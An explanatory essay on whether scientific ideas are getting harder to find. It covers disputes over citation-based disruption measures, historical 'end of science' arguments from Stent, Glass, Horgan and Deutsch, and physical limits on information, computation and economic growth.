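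The index takes all later papers that cite the paper in question, its references, or both. It subtracts the number that cite both from the number that cite only the paper itself, then divides by the total. For example, if 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only its references, the index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. It can range from −1 to 1.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption index for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field Park and colleagues studied. For patents, it fell by between 79% and 92% from 1980 to 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. These figures suggest that science was still producing breakthroughs but publishing far more papers for each one, as one would expect from Bloom and colleagues' results.

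Holst and colleagues (2024) argue that missing data produced the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show that later papers cite the same references, so every paper that cites the original counts as evidence of disruption and the index is exactly 1. Suppose that papers with listed references always average 0.02 and that the database lacks references for 10% of early papers but only 1% of later ones. The average then falls from about 0.12 to about 0.03, a drop of about 75%, even though papers have not become less disruptive.

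Holst and colleagues found that the original paper's calculations included entries listed without references, which a plotting error had hidden from its graphs. When they checked the source documents, most did contain references. They also report that the decline appeared even when a simulation shuffled citations at random, as long as these entries stayed in the data.

Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after excluding these entries, even with their critics' preferred data and methods. They say the critics' dataset contains nearly three times as many papers without references as their own, and that the critics' statistical model also shows a statistically significant decline. But with tens of millions of papers, even a tiny decline would be significant, so its size matters more. They maintain that it is large enough to matter in practice. Until other researchers agree on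 the size of the decline, the original drop of more than 90% is poor evidence for how fast science is changing.

A real decline in the index could also reflect changes in how people cite. When reference lists get longer, later papers are more likely to share a reference with an earlier paper, which lowers the earlier paper's score even if its findings are just as original.

### A forecast from 1963

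The historian of science Derek de Solla Price predicted in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the growth of science would level off. He had found that the number of scientific journals and papers had doubled roughly every 15 years for about two centuries. The number of scientists had been growing much faster than the population, and Price calculated that if this continued, there would eventually be more scientists than people. He concluded that the exponential growth was the early part of an S-shaped curve, which would start to flatten within decades.

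Growth in publications has slowed only slightly since then. Jones reports growth of 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, which would multiply annual output between five and nine times in 50 years, compared with ten times at Price's rate. The plateau has not arrived, but Price's argument about its cause still holds, because the share of people who work as scientists can't exceed 100%. If one person in a thousand were a researcher today and the population stayed constant, growth of 4.3% a year in the number of researchers (about the average in Bloom and colleagues' data) would make everyone a researcher in about 165 years.

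Price forecast a limit on effort, not on what there is to discover. In the diminishing-returns model, with a β of 3.1, effort that grows by 4.3% a year sustains growth in A of about 1.4% a year. If effort then stopped growing, the growth rate of A would halve in about 23 years and fall to a quarter of a percent after a century. A would still rise by about 70% over that century and would keep rising without limit, but ever more slowly.

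### Innovation as mining

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog *Cold Takes*, thinks we should expect this kind of slowdown by default. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, he prefers to think of innovators as miners, who bring up sooner what someone else would probably have found later. People tend instead to think of an innovator as creating an idea from nothing, so that the world owes the whole benefit to that person.

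If a discovery would have happened ten years later anyway, the discoverer deserves credit for ten years of its benefits rather than all of them. Someone far ahead of their time may have contributed little, because an idea that nobody used for fifty years could have been found at any point in those years with the same benefit. Cases of independent discovery, such as Newton and Leibniz each developing calculus, support the view that discoveries would have happened anyway.

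Karnofsky sees a similar pattern in art. Populations and access to education have grown enormously, but the number of works critics regard as great does not seem to have kept up. He argues that this is because many acclaimed works could only have been done once. A composer who wrote like Beethoven today would not be doing anything new, and he doubts that a clone of Beethoven would become as famous as the original.

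The artistic evidence is weaker than the scientific evidence, because critical acclaim is partly a ranking. A list of the hundred greatest symphonies includes only a hundred however many people are composing, so the number of listed symphonies per composer would fall as the number of composers rose, even if each generation wrote better music than the last. It is also harder to believe that someone else would have written *Hamlet* than that someone else would have found calculus, although Karnofsky claims only that others would have had a chance to produce something similar.

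Copyright may cause some of the scarcity in art. Scientists can build openly on each other's results, but a novelist who wants to use the characters of *Star Wars* needs permission from their owner. Karnofsky thinks we would get more and better art if copyright were weaker and artists could extend existing works freely.

His remedies for stagnation show that he does not have a finite stock in mind. He wants more people to have a chance to become scientists and artists, through population growth or wider access to education, or advanced AI to do the same work. More effort can keep progress going under diminishing returns, but it would use up a finite stock sooner.

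### Getting better at finding ideas

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. Past progress gives researchers better instruments and methods, and it makes societies rich enough to support more research. Growth was slowest in the distant past, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it must depend on more than how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

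Crawford's reply is a good argument against inferring stagnation from a positive β, but it doesn't show that research productivity hasn't fallen. Bloom and colleagues' measure already includes the help researchers get from computers, microscopes and earlier theories, and it still fell 41-fold. Either problems got harder more quickly than tools improved, or something else, such as duplicated work or worse markets, reduced what researchers achieved. Growth continued because research effort rose 23-fold, so the argument depends on whether societies can keep adding researchers or find substitutes for them.

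The long history of accelerating growth suggests that β may not be constant. Writing, printing and the scientific method probably made whole populations better at research. Similar inventions may follow, and a β estimated from the past ninety years would not predict the effects of future ones.

### Why the figures cannot rule out a ceiling

Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy are compatible with very different futures. The table shows three models in which research productivity starts at 100 and falls 41-fold while A rises from 1 to 3.3. The first is the diminishing-returns model. The second multiplies the first model's research productivity by (1 − A/K), the factor that produces a plateau in the logistic model. K is set at ten times the present level of A. The third is the finite-stock model with research effort included.

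| Model | At A = 2 | At A = 3.3 (now) | Further rise possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, β = 3.1 | 11.7 | 2.4 | Unlimited |
| Diminishing returns with a distant ceiling, β = 3.04 | 11.8 | 2.4 | Tenfold |
| Finite stock | 30.1 | 2.4 | 6% |

Better data could test the finite-stock version, which predicts a much slower decline at first and a much steeper one later, with the apparent β rising from 1.4 to about 17. It also predicts that productivity will stop growing after rising another 6%, which would take about six years at 1% a year.

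No realistic improvement in the data would distinguish between the other two models today. Their predictions differ by about 1% at the midpoint, far less than the uncertainty in any measure of R&D or productivity, and a small change in β almost completely offsets the ceiling's effect. The difference would grow as A approached K. If productivity grew 1% a year, it would reach five times its present level in about 160 years, and research productivity would then be nearly 40% lower with the ceiling than without it.

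## Is there a finite amount to discover?

Data on research effort can't reveal a distant ceiling. In a few fields, however, people knew where the end was before they reached it.

### Fields that finished

Explorers had found every continent by 1820, when they first sighted Antarctica. An essay in American Heritage describes how the age of discovery faded as explorers filled in the last blanks on the map. Because they knew the size of the Earth, whose surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, they could tell how little was left to map. No continents remain to be found, although geographers can always add finer detail.

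In *Checkers is solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced a proof that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*, the team had to evaluate only about 10¹⁴ of them, or one in 5 million. To prove that a player can avoid losing, a program needs to find only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore the other replies. The rules determine every possible position, so no later discovery can change the result.

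In 1948, Claude Shannon proved that reliable communication at a given rate requires a minimum signal strength, but he did not show engineers how to reach that limit with error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) describes a code that, by calculation, comes within 0.0045 decibels of the limit for very long messages on one standard type of noisy channel. It needs only about 0.1% more power than the theoretical minimum. In simulation, a simpler code came within 0.04 decibels, or about 0.9%.

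Engineers can use Shannon's theorem to calculate how much power they could still save, even though nobody has found a perfect code. But the theorem doesn't cover every improvement they might want. The simulated code worked on blocks of ten million bits, so engineers could still look for codes with shorter blocks or faster decoding.

In all these fields, people knew the boundary from something other than their record of discoveries. In *The problem of future knowledge*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012) argues that science as a whole has no such boundary to measure against. He points out that we can estimate how much gold or oil remains because we know the extent of the Earth. To estimate how much knowledge remains, we would have to rely on our current picture of nature, but we are trying to find out whether that picture is complete.

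### The case that science is nearly complete

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress was about to end. According to a review of the book by the Caltech scientists Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent thought that chemistry and biology had no deep problems left, or soon would have none. He considered physics open-ended, but expected it to become too expensive and its aims too obscure. He also thought that success would weaken the motive for research, because people who grow up in security have less drive to master their surroundings.

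Dickerson objects that Stent says chemistry and biology end because their subject matter is finite, yet physics ends because its subject matter is infinite. He also compares Stent to a Neolithic farmer who measures progress by the number of species people have domesticated. After the first rapid successes with grasses, beans, dogs, sheep and cattle, the farmer would have concluded that progress had stopped. He could not have foreseen that the surplus food would support craftsmen, cities and writing.

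The geneticist Bentley Glass made a similar case to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1970. In passages quoted in Today in Science History's *H. Bentley Glass Quotes*, he compares scientists to explorers who have mapped a continent's main rivers and mountain chains and have only details left to fill in. He concluded that the laws of life are finite in number and mostly understood already, because living things share a genetic code and much of their chemistry. Time reported his view that people had discovered these laws "for all time to come". But that January, Glass had said that biology's greatest problems still lay ahead, and that discoveries about memory, development and ageing would be at least as fundamental as recent ones. The two statements are consistent only if a discovery can be fundamental without adding a new law.

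In *The Character of Physical Law*, based on his 1964 lectures, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the search for physical laws to the discovery of America, which can happen only once. He did not expect new laws to keep appearing for another thousand years. He thought physicists might find a complete set, whose predictions always agree with experiment, or might explain 99.9% of phenomena and then face small discrepancies, each more expensive to measure and less interesting than the last. The first outcome would exhaust a finite stock of laws, and the second would be a case of diminishing returns.

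Either ending would be hard to recognise, by Feynman's own account of physics. He explains in the same lecture that experiments can prove a law wrong but never finally prove it right, and that a tiny discrepancy can require an enormous change in theory. Newton's law of gravity predicted Mercury's orbit almost perfectly, but physicists needed Einstein's entirely different account of space and time to remove the remaining error. Physicists who had explained 99.9% of phenomena therefore could not tell from the unexplained 0.1% how much they still had to learn.

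### Horgan's argument in four premises

The science journalist John Horgan gave the best-known version of the case in his 1996 book *The End of Science*. Horgan (1997), in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, summarises it and answers ten objections. The argument comes down to four premises:

1. There are only a limited number of fundamental theories to find. (Horgan calls a theory fundamental in proportion to how broadly it applies in space and time.)
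2. Scientists have already found most of these theories, and they are essentially true.
3. The deep questions that remain, such as why the universe exists, are beyond the reach of any feasible experiment.
4. All other research fills in details or applies what scientists already know.

If these claims are all true, no future discovery in pure science will match evolution or quantum mechanics. But knowledge could still grow. As the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder explains on her blog, Backreaction (2018), Horgan expects people to keep learning from existing knowledge and using it to improve their lives.

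Horgan's main example of a question that experiments cannot answer is superstring theory, which treats matter and energy as the vibrations of tiny strings. Observing the strings directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around. He calls such theories "ironic science" because, like literary criticism, they amount to interesting opinions that never converge on the truth. But indirect evidence can also support a theory, and physicists accepted atoms on that basis decades before anyone produced an image of one.

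Horgan has come to doubt that current theories are essentially true. In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) writes that studying quantum mechanics made physics look "ripe for revolution", because experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space and time. In *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025) hopes that quantum computers might revive the exchange between theory and experiment. But in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science*, Horgan (2026) maintains that scientists will never surpass their greatest past discoveries. He now thinks applied science is slowing too, and cites the study by Park and colleagues that reported a decline in disruptive papers, though the size of that decline is disputed.

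*John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) lists dark energy and the Higgs boson among the discoveries made since Horgan's book. The Higgs boson fits his argument fairly well, because physicists had predicted it in the 1960s and its discovery completed an existing theory. Dark energy is harder to dismiss as a counterexample. Astronomers inferred it in 1998 from the accelerating expansion of the universe, and nobody has explained it. It seems to exist throughout space, so a theory of it would be fundamental by Horgan's definition.

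### Finding the laws and using them

Even a complete list of laws would leave most of their consequences to work out. Glass claimed that chemical knowledge would be complete once chemists had identified the properties of the 100 or so elements, "singly and in combination". But there are vastly more combinations than elements. Living things build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, and there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100 amino acids. A chemist who knew the laws that govern atoms still wouldn't know which of these chains would make a good medicine.

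Working out the consequences of known laws can also be slow. Feynman gives the example of superconductivity, in which some metals conduct electricity without resistance at low temperatures. Physicists already knew the laws behind it, but they took about thirty years after the arrival of quantum mechanics to explain it.

Horgan sees some merit in comparing applied science to chess, where a few rules allow an almost endless number of games. But he argued in 1997 that the limits of applied science were also coming into sight, and gave fusion power, ageing and cancer as examples. He noted that US cancer death rates had been roughly flat for fifty years. They have since fallen by about a third from their 1991 peak, so that plateau was not a limit.

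The comparison with chess shows only that people won't run out of things to try. In Jones's model of recipes, there can be endless new combinations, but if their quality has an upper limit, further improvements become almost worthless.

### Do answers raise new questions?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science never runs out of problems because it creates them. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he described a cycle in which people start with a problem, propose a theory, eliminate its errors and arrive at a new problem. Rescher gives an example from Louis Pasteur's research on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of the disease, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. This raised the question of how weakened germs protect against strong ones.

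Science could keep raising new problems forever and still converge on the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* notes that Popper also thought successive theories may approach the truth.

Rescher credits Immanuel Kant with the principle that every answer raises further questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* gives a precise version, in which each newly answered question supplies a presupposition for at least one more open question. For example, nobody in antiquity could have asked for the half-life of californium, a radioactive element, because people first had to learn that elements exist and that some decay.

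A small change to the finite-stock model makes it possible to calculate what the principle achieves. Suppose that K questions are open at the start and that each answer raises q new ones on average. If A is the number of questions people have answered, then K + qA − A are still open, and

dA/dt = k(K − (1 − q)A)

If each answer raises q new questions on average and q is below 1, the total number of answers is limited to K/(1 − q), where K is the number of questions at the start. With 100 questions at the start and a q of 0.9, people answer 1,000 in total and then run out, even though nine in ten answers may each have raised a new question. If q is exactly 1, there are always 100 open questions, and the number of answers keeps growing linearly. If q is above 1, growth eventually compounds.

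Under Rescher's principle, q is at least 1, so there is no ceiling on the number of answers. But the principle is a generalisation from the history of science so far, and q could fall below 1. Rescher also points out that even if a body of science answered every question it allowed people to ask, it might not be complete, because people might lack the imagination to ask more.

Horgan accepts that answers always raise new questions, but thinks the questions scientists can answer are mostly about details, such as when our ancestors began to walk upright. In that case, there could be an unlimited number of answers whose total importance was still limited. For example, if each round of questions were worth 90% as much as the round before, all the rounds combined could never be worth more than ten times the first.

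The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already observed a decline of this kind in chemistry. The early chemist William Wollaston made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, but a thousand chemists in Peirce's day could not match them with elaborate equipment. Rescher replies that this view treats science like geography, in which later explorers fill ever smaller gaps. He thinks major advances change the framework, so later ones can be as important as earlier ones.

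Rescher's estimate of the pace of science is less encouraging. In *Epistemetrics*, he proposes a law of logarithmic returns, under which the number of important results grows only with the logarithm of the total effort. If the first 1,000 researcher-years produce 30 important results and each tenfold increase in the total adds 10 more, reaching 40 results takes 10,000 researcher-years and reaching 60 takes a million. A community of 1,000 researchers would reach 60 results after 1,000 years and 70 after 10,000 years.

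Cotton-Barratt points out that under this law, exponentially growing effort produces results at a steady rate, and says that Rescher started from this pattern. The law has no ceiling, but fitting the diminishing-returns equation to it would give a β that rises as results accumulate. A rising β therefore does not by itself establish that the stock of ideas is finite.

### Deutsch's argument for unlimited progress

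The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people may be only at the start of an unlimited growth of knowledge. He attributes progress to good explanations, which are hard to change without losing their ability to account for the facts. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons and implies that winter in one hemisphere is summer in the other. A myth that attributes winter to a goddess's grief is easy to change, because a different goddess would explain winter equally well.

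Deutsch also thinks that human understanding is universal. Some systems become universal after a small change. Ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number, and a computer with a few basic operations can run any program if it has enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks people crossed a similar threshold and can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. This would remove one of the limits Horgan proposes, the weakness of the human brain.

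He then argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid. If something stayed impossible whatever anyone knew, its impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and so a consequence of natural law. This is a useful reply to anyone who calls a particular problem permanently insoluble, because they then have to say which law prevents a solution.

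But even if Deutsch is right about this, it doesn't follow that progress can continue for ever. A field can have a finite number of problems, all of them soluble. No law of nature prevented people from solving checkers, for example, and once they had proved that perfect play leads to a draw, that question was closed. Deutsch also holds, with Popper, that new problems are inevitable, but that claim needs its own defence.

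Things that are possible separately may be impossible together. Someone with a month's holiday could visit any country in the world, but not all of them. Similarly, the laws of nature might allow each advance but rule out an endless series of them, because the series would require more memory or energy than the universe can provide.

The phrase "the right knowledge" also leaves out the time people need to find it. Opening a safe with a 100-digit combination breaks no law of physics and is easy for anyone who knows the number. A machine testing a billion combinations a second would need more than 10⁸³ years to try them all. Deutsch would reply that explanations let people avoid blind search, which is often true, but he has no proof that there is always a shortcut.

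### What Gödel's theorem proves

Mathematics has the best claim to be inexhaustible, because of a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could generate, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true exactly when it has no proof from those axioms. If everything provable from the axioms is true, then G cannot have a proof, because a proof would make it false. Since G has no proof, it is true.

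Mathematicians can add G to the list as a new axiom, but then another sentence is unprovable from the longer list. However often they repeat this, some truths of arithmetic remain unprovable from the list. Stent accepted that mathematics had been open-ended since Gödel, but he doubted whether evolution had equipped the human brain for mathematics' future problems.

The theorem doesn't show that the remaining truths are interesting or useful. Arithmetic already had infinitely many truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, and nobody would call working through them progress. Sentences like G are mostly contrived for the proof, and mathematicians could go on adding them forever without learning much.

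Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example. It says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero, even though they can grow enormously first. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it, although stronger axioms can. Neither Gödel's theorem nor a few examples of this kind guarantee an endless supply of natural ones.

Gödel's theorem is also compatible with a complete list of physical laws. In 1981, Horgan recalls, Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a final theory by 1999. Hawking later gave up this hope, partly because of Gödel. But the theorem concerns what people can prove from a set of axioms, and a short list of laws can have consequences that no general method can work out. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of squares, fit into a few lines, yet no program can determine, for every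 pair of patterns, whether the first will ever turn into the second.

### Art and custom

Stent thought the arts were ending too, because artists had relaxed the rules of style until no further change was possible. Dickerson replies that Stent was generalizing from his dislike of modern art, and that his account of music ignored jazz and the return of older harmonies in rock.

Horgan assumes almost the opposite. He says that science could continue forever if scientists invented things, as artists do, but not if they discover what is already there. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because art can also be described as discovery. A 74-minute compact disc holds about 6.3 billion bits, so the number of possible recordings is finite, about 10^(1.9 billion). In this sense, Beethoven discovered his Ninth Symphony among the possible recordings, nearly all of which are noise.

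This description omits the main difference between a symphony and a gold nugget. The symphony's value depends partly on what its listeners have heard before, whereas the nugget's weight is the same whatever miners have already found. A new work can make similar ones less valuable, which is why Karnofsky doubts that a second Beethoven would become famous today. It can also create opportunities, as when a successful film makes a parody worth writing. The equation for questions and answers also applies here, with q as the number of opportunities each work creates. But q depends partly on what audiences choose to care about, so nobody could measure the stock in advance.

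Customs are more clearly human creations. The offside rule in football and the value of a banknote exist only as long as people accept them, so no explorer could have found them. But people still have to discover the consequences of the rules they adopt. People invented the rules of checkers, for example, and later used computers to work out the result of perfect play. A society that has solved one game can always invent another, so it need never run out of things to discover. It is less certain that this makes anyone better off, because a new game takes time from an old one and players gain only if they prefer the new one.

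## What limits does physics set on knowledge and growth?

Even if there is always more to discover, a society needs matter to record what it knows and energy to work out anything new. Physicists have estimated how much of each the universe can supply. According to current cosmology, both amounts are finite, which limits economic growth as well as knowledge.

### How much information fits in a region

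An object stores information by being in one of several distinguishable states. A coin on a table shows heads or tails, so it stores one bit. An object with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Physicists express the same count as entropy, S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that an object's size and energy set an upper limit on its entropy. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the formula:

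S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is the object's total energy, including its mass energy (mc²), c is the speed of light, and ħ is a constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. In bits, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre can therefore hold at most about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

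In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein (2008) supports the limit partly with thought experiments about black holes. When an object falls into a black hole, the object's entropy disappears from the outside world. Total entropy should not fall, so the black hole must gain at least as much entropy as the object had. That gain depends on the object's energy and size.

Adding mass to the litre raises the limit until the contents collapse into a black hole. This happens at about seven Earth masses, when the litre holds about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, the most any technology could store in that volume.

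Physicists still disagree about how to state the bound. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes many counterexamples that arise from counting the energy of the fields inside a container but not the energy of its walls. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) reports that Casini's version is proven and widely accepted but doesn't fully capture Bekenstein's idea that size and energy limit information. These disputes matter little for growth, because a quantity that keeps doubling would reach a limit twice as high only one doubling later.

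### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. Erasing a bit resets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Under the laws of motion, two different states never become one, so the difference between them must remain somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

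At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, though real computers use far more. At that minimum, erasing 10²³ bits, roughly the capacity of all the world's storage devices, would take about 290 joules, enough to lift a 30-kilogram child by one metre.

Computing without erasing has no such minimum. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, so in principle it loses no information and need not produce heat. But a computer with finite memory eventually has to erase old data to make room for new, and it also has to remove errors.

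### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd asked how powerful a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. That is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ if all the computer's mass is used as energy. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly.

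Lloyd estimates the memory of this "ultimate laptop" at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's limit. To use all of it, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, the machine would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to remove the errors, roughly the power output of the Sun.

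Ordinary matter sets a more plausible limit. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and experimenters have already stored information in single nuclei. A laptop with a one-terabyte drive holds about 10¹³ bits, so it would reach one bit per nucleus after about 40 more doublings, or about 120 years if storage density doubled every three years. After that, a society that wanted more memory would mostly have to use more matter.

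### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, and an expanding universe cools. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) saw that this might allow endless thought on a finite supply of energy. In *Time Without End*, he assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain rather than its material, and that a copy running at half the temperature would live at half the speed and notice no difference.

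Under these assumptions, power use falls with the square of the temperature. A society at half the temperature uses a quarter of the power and takes twice as long over each thought, so each thought uses half as much energy. If the society keeps cooling, the energy used per thought falls towards zero.

The most waste heat a society can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature. The heat it produces falls more slowly, so below a certain temperature it can't radiate all of that heat. Dyson's solution is for the society to think for a while, then hibernate while its radiators catch up, with hibernation taking up a growing share of the time.

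In Dyson's example, the society's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in inverse proportion to the 3/8 power of the universe's age. The total time it experiences then grows without limit, as the 1/4 power of that age, but its total energy use is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules for its entire future, which the Sun radiates within hours.

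This growth has no ceiling, but it is extremely slow. The society's total experience doubles each time the universe's age increases 16-fold. The diminishing-returns model gives the same curve when β is 4.

Memory would grow even more slowly. A fixed number of atoms can hold only a fixed number of digital bits, so Dyson proposed storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, the number of digits to which the society can measure the angle grows with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in the age of the universe adds the same number of digits. Dyson accepted that this would severely limit how quickly a society could acquire permanent knowledge.

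### Why accelerating expansion defeats the plan

Dyson wrote before the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If the dark energy behind the acceleration keeps a constant density, every observer has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them, because the distance grows faster than light can cross it. Quantum theory implies that the observer also receives faint radiation from the horizon, at a constant temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins.

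Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* why this makes Dyson's plan fail. A society can't stay colder than its surroundings without running a refrigerator, which uses more energy than the lower temperature saves. Each thought therefore requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

They also argue that thought could not continue forever even in a universe without constant dark energy. They calculate that no civilisation could collect an infinite amount of energy in any expanding universe. A civilisation that hibernated would depend on alarm clocks to wake it, and these would eventually break with nobody awake to repair them. A finite system also has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next, which it can no longer cross once its surroundings are cold enough.

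Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, conceded that these arguments apply to digital life but denied that they apply to analog life. He imagined a living cloud of dust grains that spreads out as it cools. The number of states available to each grain keeps growing, so the gap never stops it. But Dyson's reply requires a universe that keeps cooling. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing a later work by Dyson, reports that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion continues to accelerate.

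In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computation an accelerating universe allows. They imagined machines that spread outwards at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. A machine that travels more than halfway to the horizon can't send anything back, so only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is usable. Expansion also weakens the returning radiation to about an eighth of its energy on average. A civilisation could therefore collect about 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. This figure is for expansion driven by dark energy alone, and allowing for the effect of matter would roughly double it.

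At the horizon's temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by that minimum gives about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, which Krauss and Starkman take as the limit on what the civilisation could process in its entire future. If it instead left the computers where the matter is and had them send home only the results, it could process about a sixth as much, because each computer would have a limited time before it lost contact.

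Reversible computing does not avoid this limit for a society that keeps learning. The society could rearrange the data it already has using little energy, but once its memory was full, it would have to erase old data to record new observations.

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits what future astronomers can discover. Krauss and Starkman estimate that in a little over two trillion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will be too stretched to detect. Astronomers could then learn about galaxies beyond the supercluster only from old records.

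### A thousand years of doubling

*The problem of what exists* puts the information associated with the horizon at about 10¹²² bits. Krauss and Starkman's figure is lower because nobody could collect everything inside the horizon.

Present storage is tiny by comparison. *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (I-Connect007, 2019) reports that the market research firm IDC expected the world's storage devices to have a capacity of 11.7 zettabytes, or about 10²³ bits, by 2023. IDC's forecasts for data generation, presented in *Flying Blind* (Larini, 2026), imply a doubling about every three years. The table shows what would happen if storage grew at that rate from 10²³ bits.

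| Limit | Bits | Doublings left | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per atom of the Earth | 10⁵⁰ | 90 | 270 |
| One bit per atom of the galaxy | 10⁷⁰ | 156 | 470 |
| Krauss and Starkman's maximum | 10¹²⁰ | 322 | 970 |
| Information associated with the horizon | 10¹²² | 329 | 990 |

The starting figure hardly matters. If the society started with 10²⁴ bits, about 325 doublings would remain before the last limit, and it would reach that limit only ten years sooner. Krauss and Starkman similarly conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. Starting from a single bit, 399 doublings at one every 18 months would take about that long.

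A society can't spread faster than light, so exponential growth in storage would have to end within a few centuries, long before it reached the cosmic limit. To reach that limit in a thousand years at this rate, the society would have to fill half the accessible universe with data in the last three years, though light travels only three light years in that time.

Bits are also a poor measure of knowledge. Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021) reports that much of the data created in 2020 consisted of temporary copies, such as downloaded films, and that people and companies kept less than 2% of the total into the following year. Such copies add no knowledge. Knowledge could even grow while storage shrank, since a general theory can replace many separate results.

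### Why 2% growth can't last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky applies similar arithmetic to the economy. At 2% a year, an economy grows by a factor of 10⁷⁰ in about 8,100 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and no one could travel beyond it in that time. After 8,200 years of such growth, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

Karnofsky doubts that this is possible. He concludes that growth at this rate is a brief phase that must end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion of faster growth. An explosion would reach the limit sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would pass 10⁷⁰ times its present size in about 233 years.

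Energy use would reach a limit much earlier. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* estimates that if energy use on Earth kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the planet's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. This is true of any energy source, including fusion. But an economy can grow without using more energy if people find more valuable ways to use it, and it can also move some of its industry into space.

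### Does value need atoms?

The economist Robin Hanson made the original version of Karnofsky's argument. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that an economy doubling every 15 years would be 10²⁰⁰ times as large after 10,000 years. Even if it used all the matter within a million light years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

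Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why growth couldn't continue forever in virtual reality, where everyone could rule a simulated utopia. This is a strong reply to anyone who measures the economy by its quantity of physical goods, because a better novel need not use more paper than a worse one.

Hanson replies that value per atom can't rise exponentially for ever either. Once people have learned everything useful about how to arrange atoms, they can become richer only by getting more of them. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, also doubts that virtual reality could be as good as Caplan's argument requires. If it were, people should be willing to give up a good life for a tiny chance of it. If the value of an income rises only with its fourth root, an income 10¹⁴⁰ times today's would be worth 10³⁵ times as much,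 and betting everything on it would be rational at any odds better than one in 10³⁵.

That conclusion depends heavily on how value rises with income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of value, an income 10¹⁴⁰ times today's is worth 465 doublings. Preferring a 1% chance of it to one certain doubling would then be bold but not absurd.

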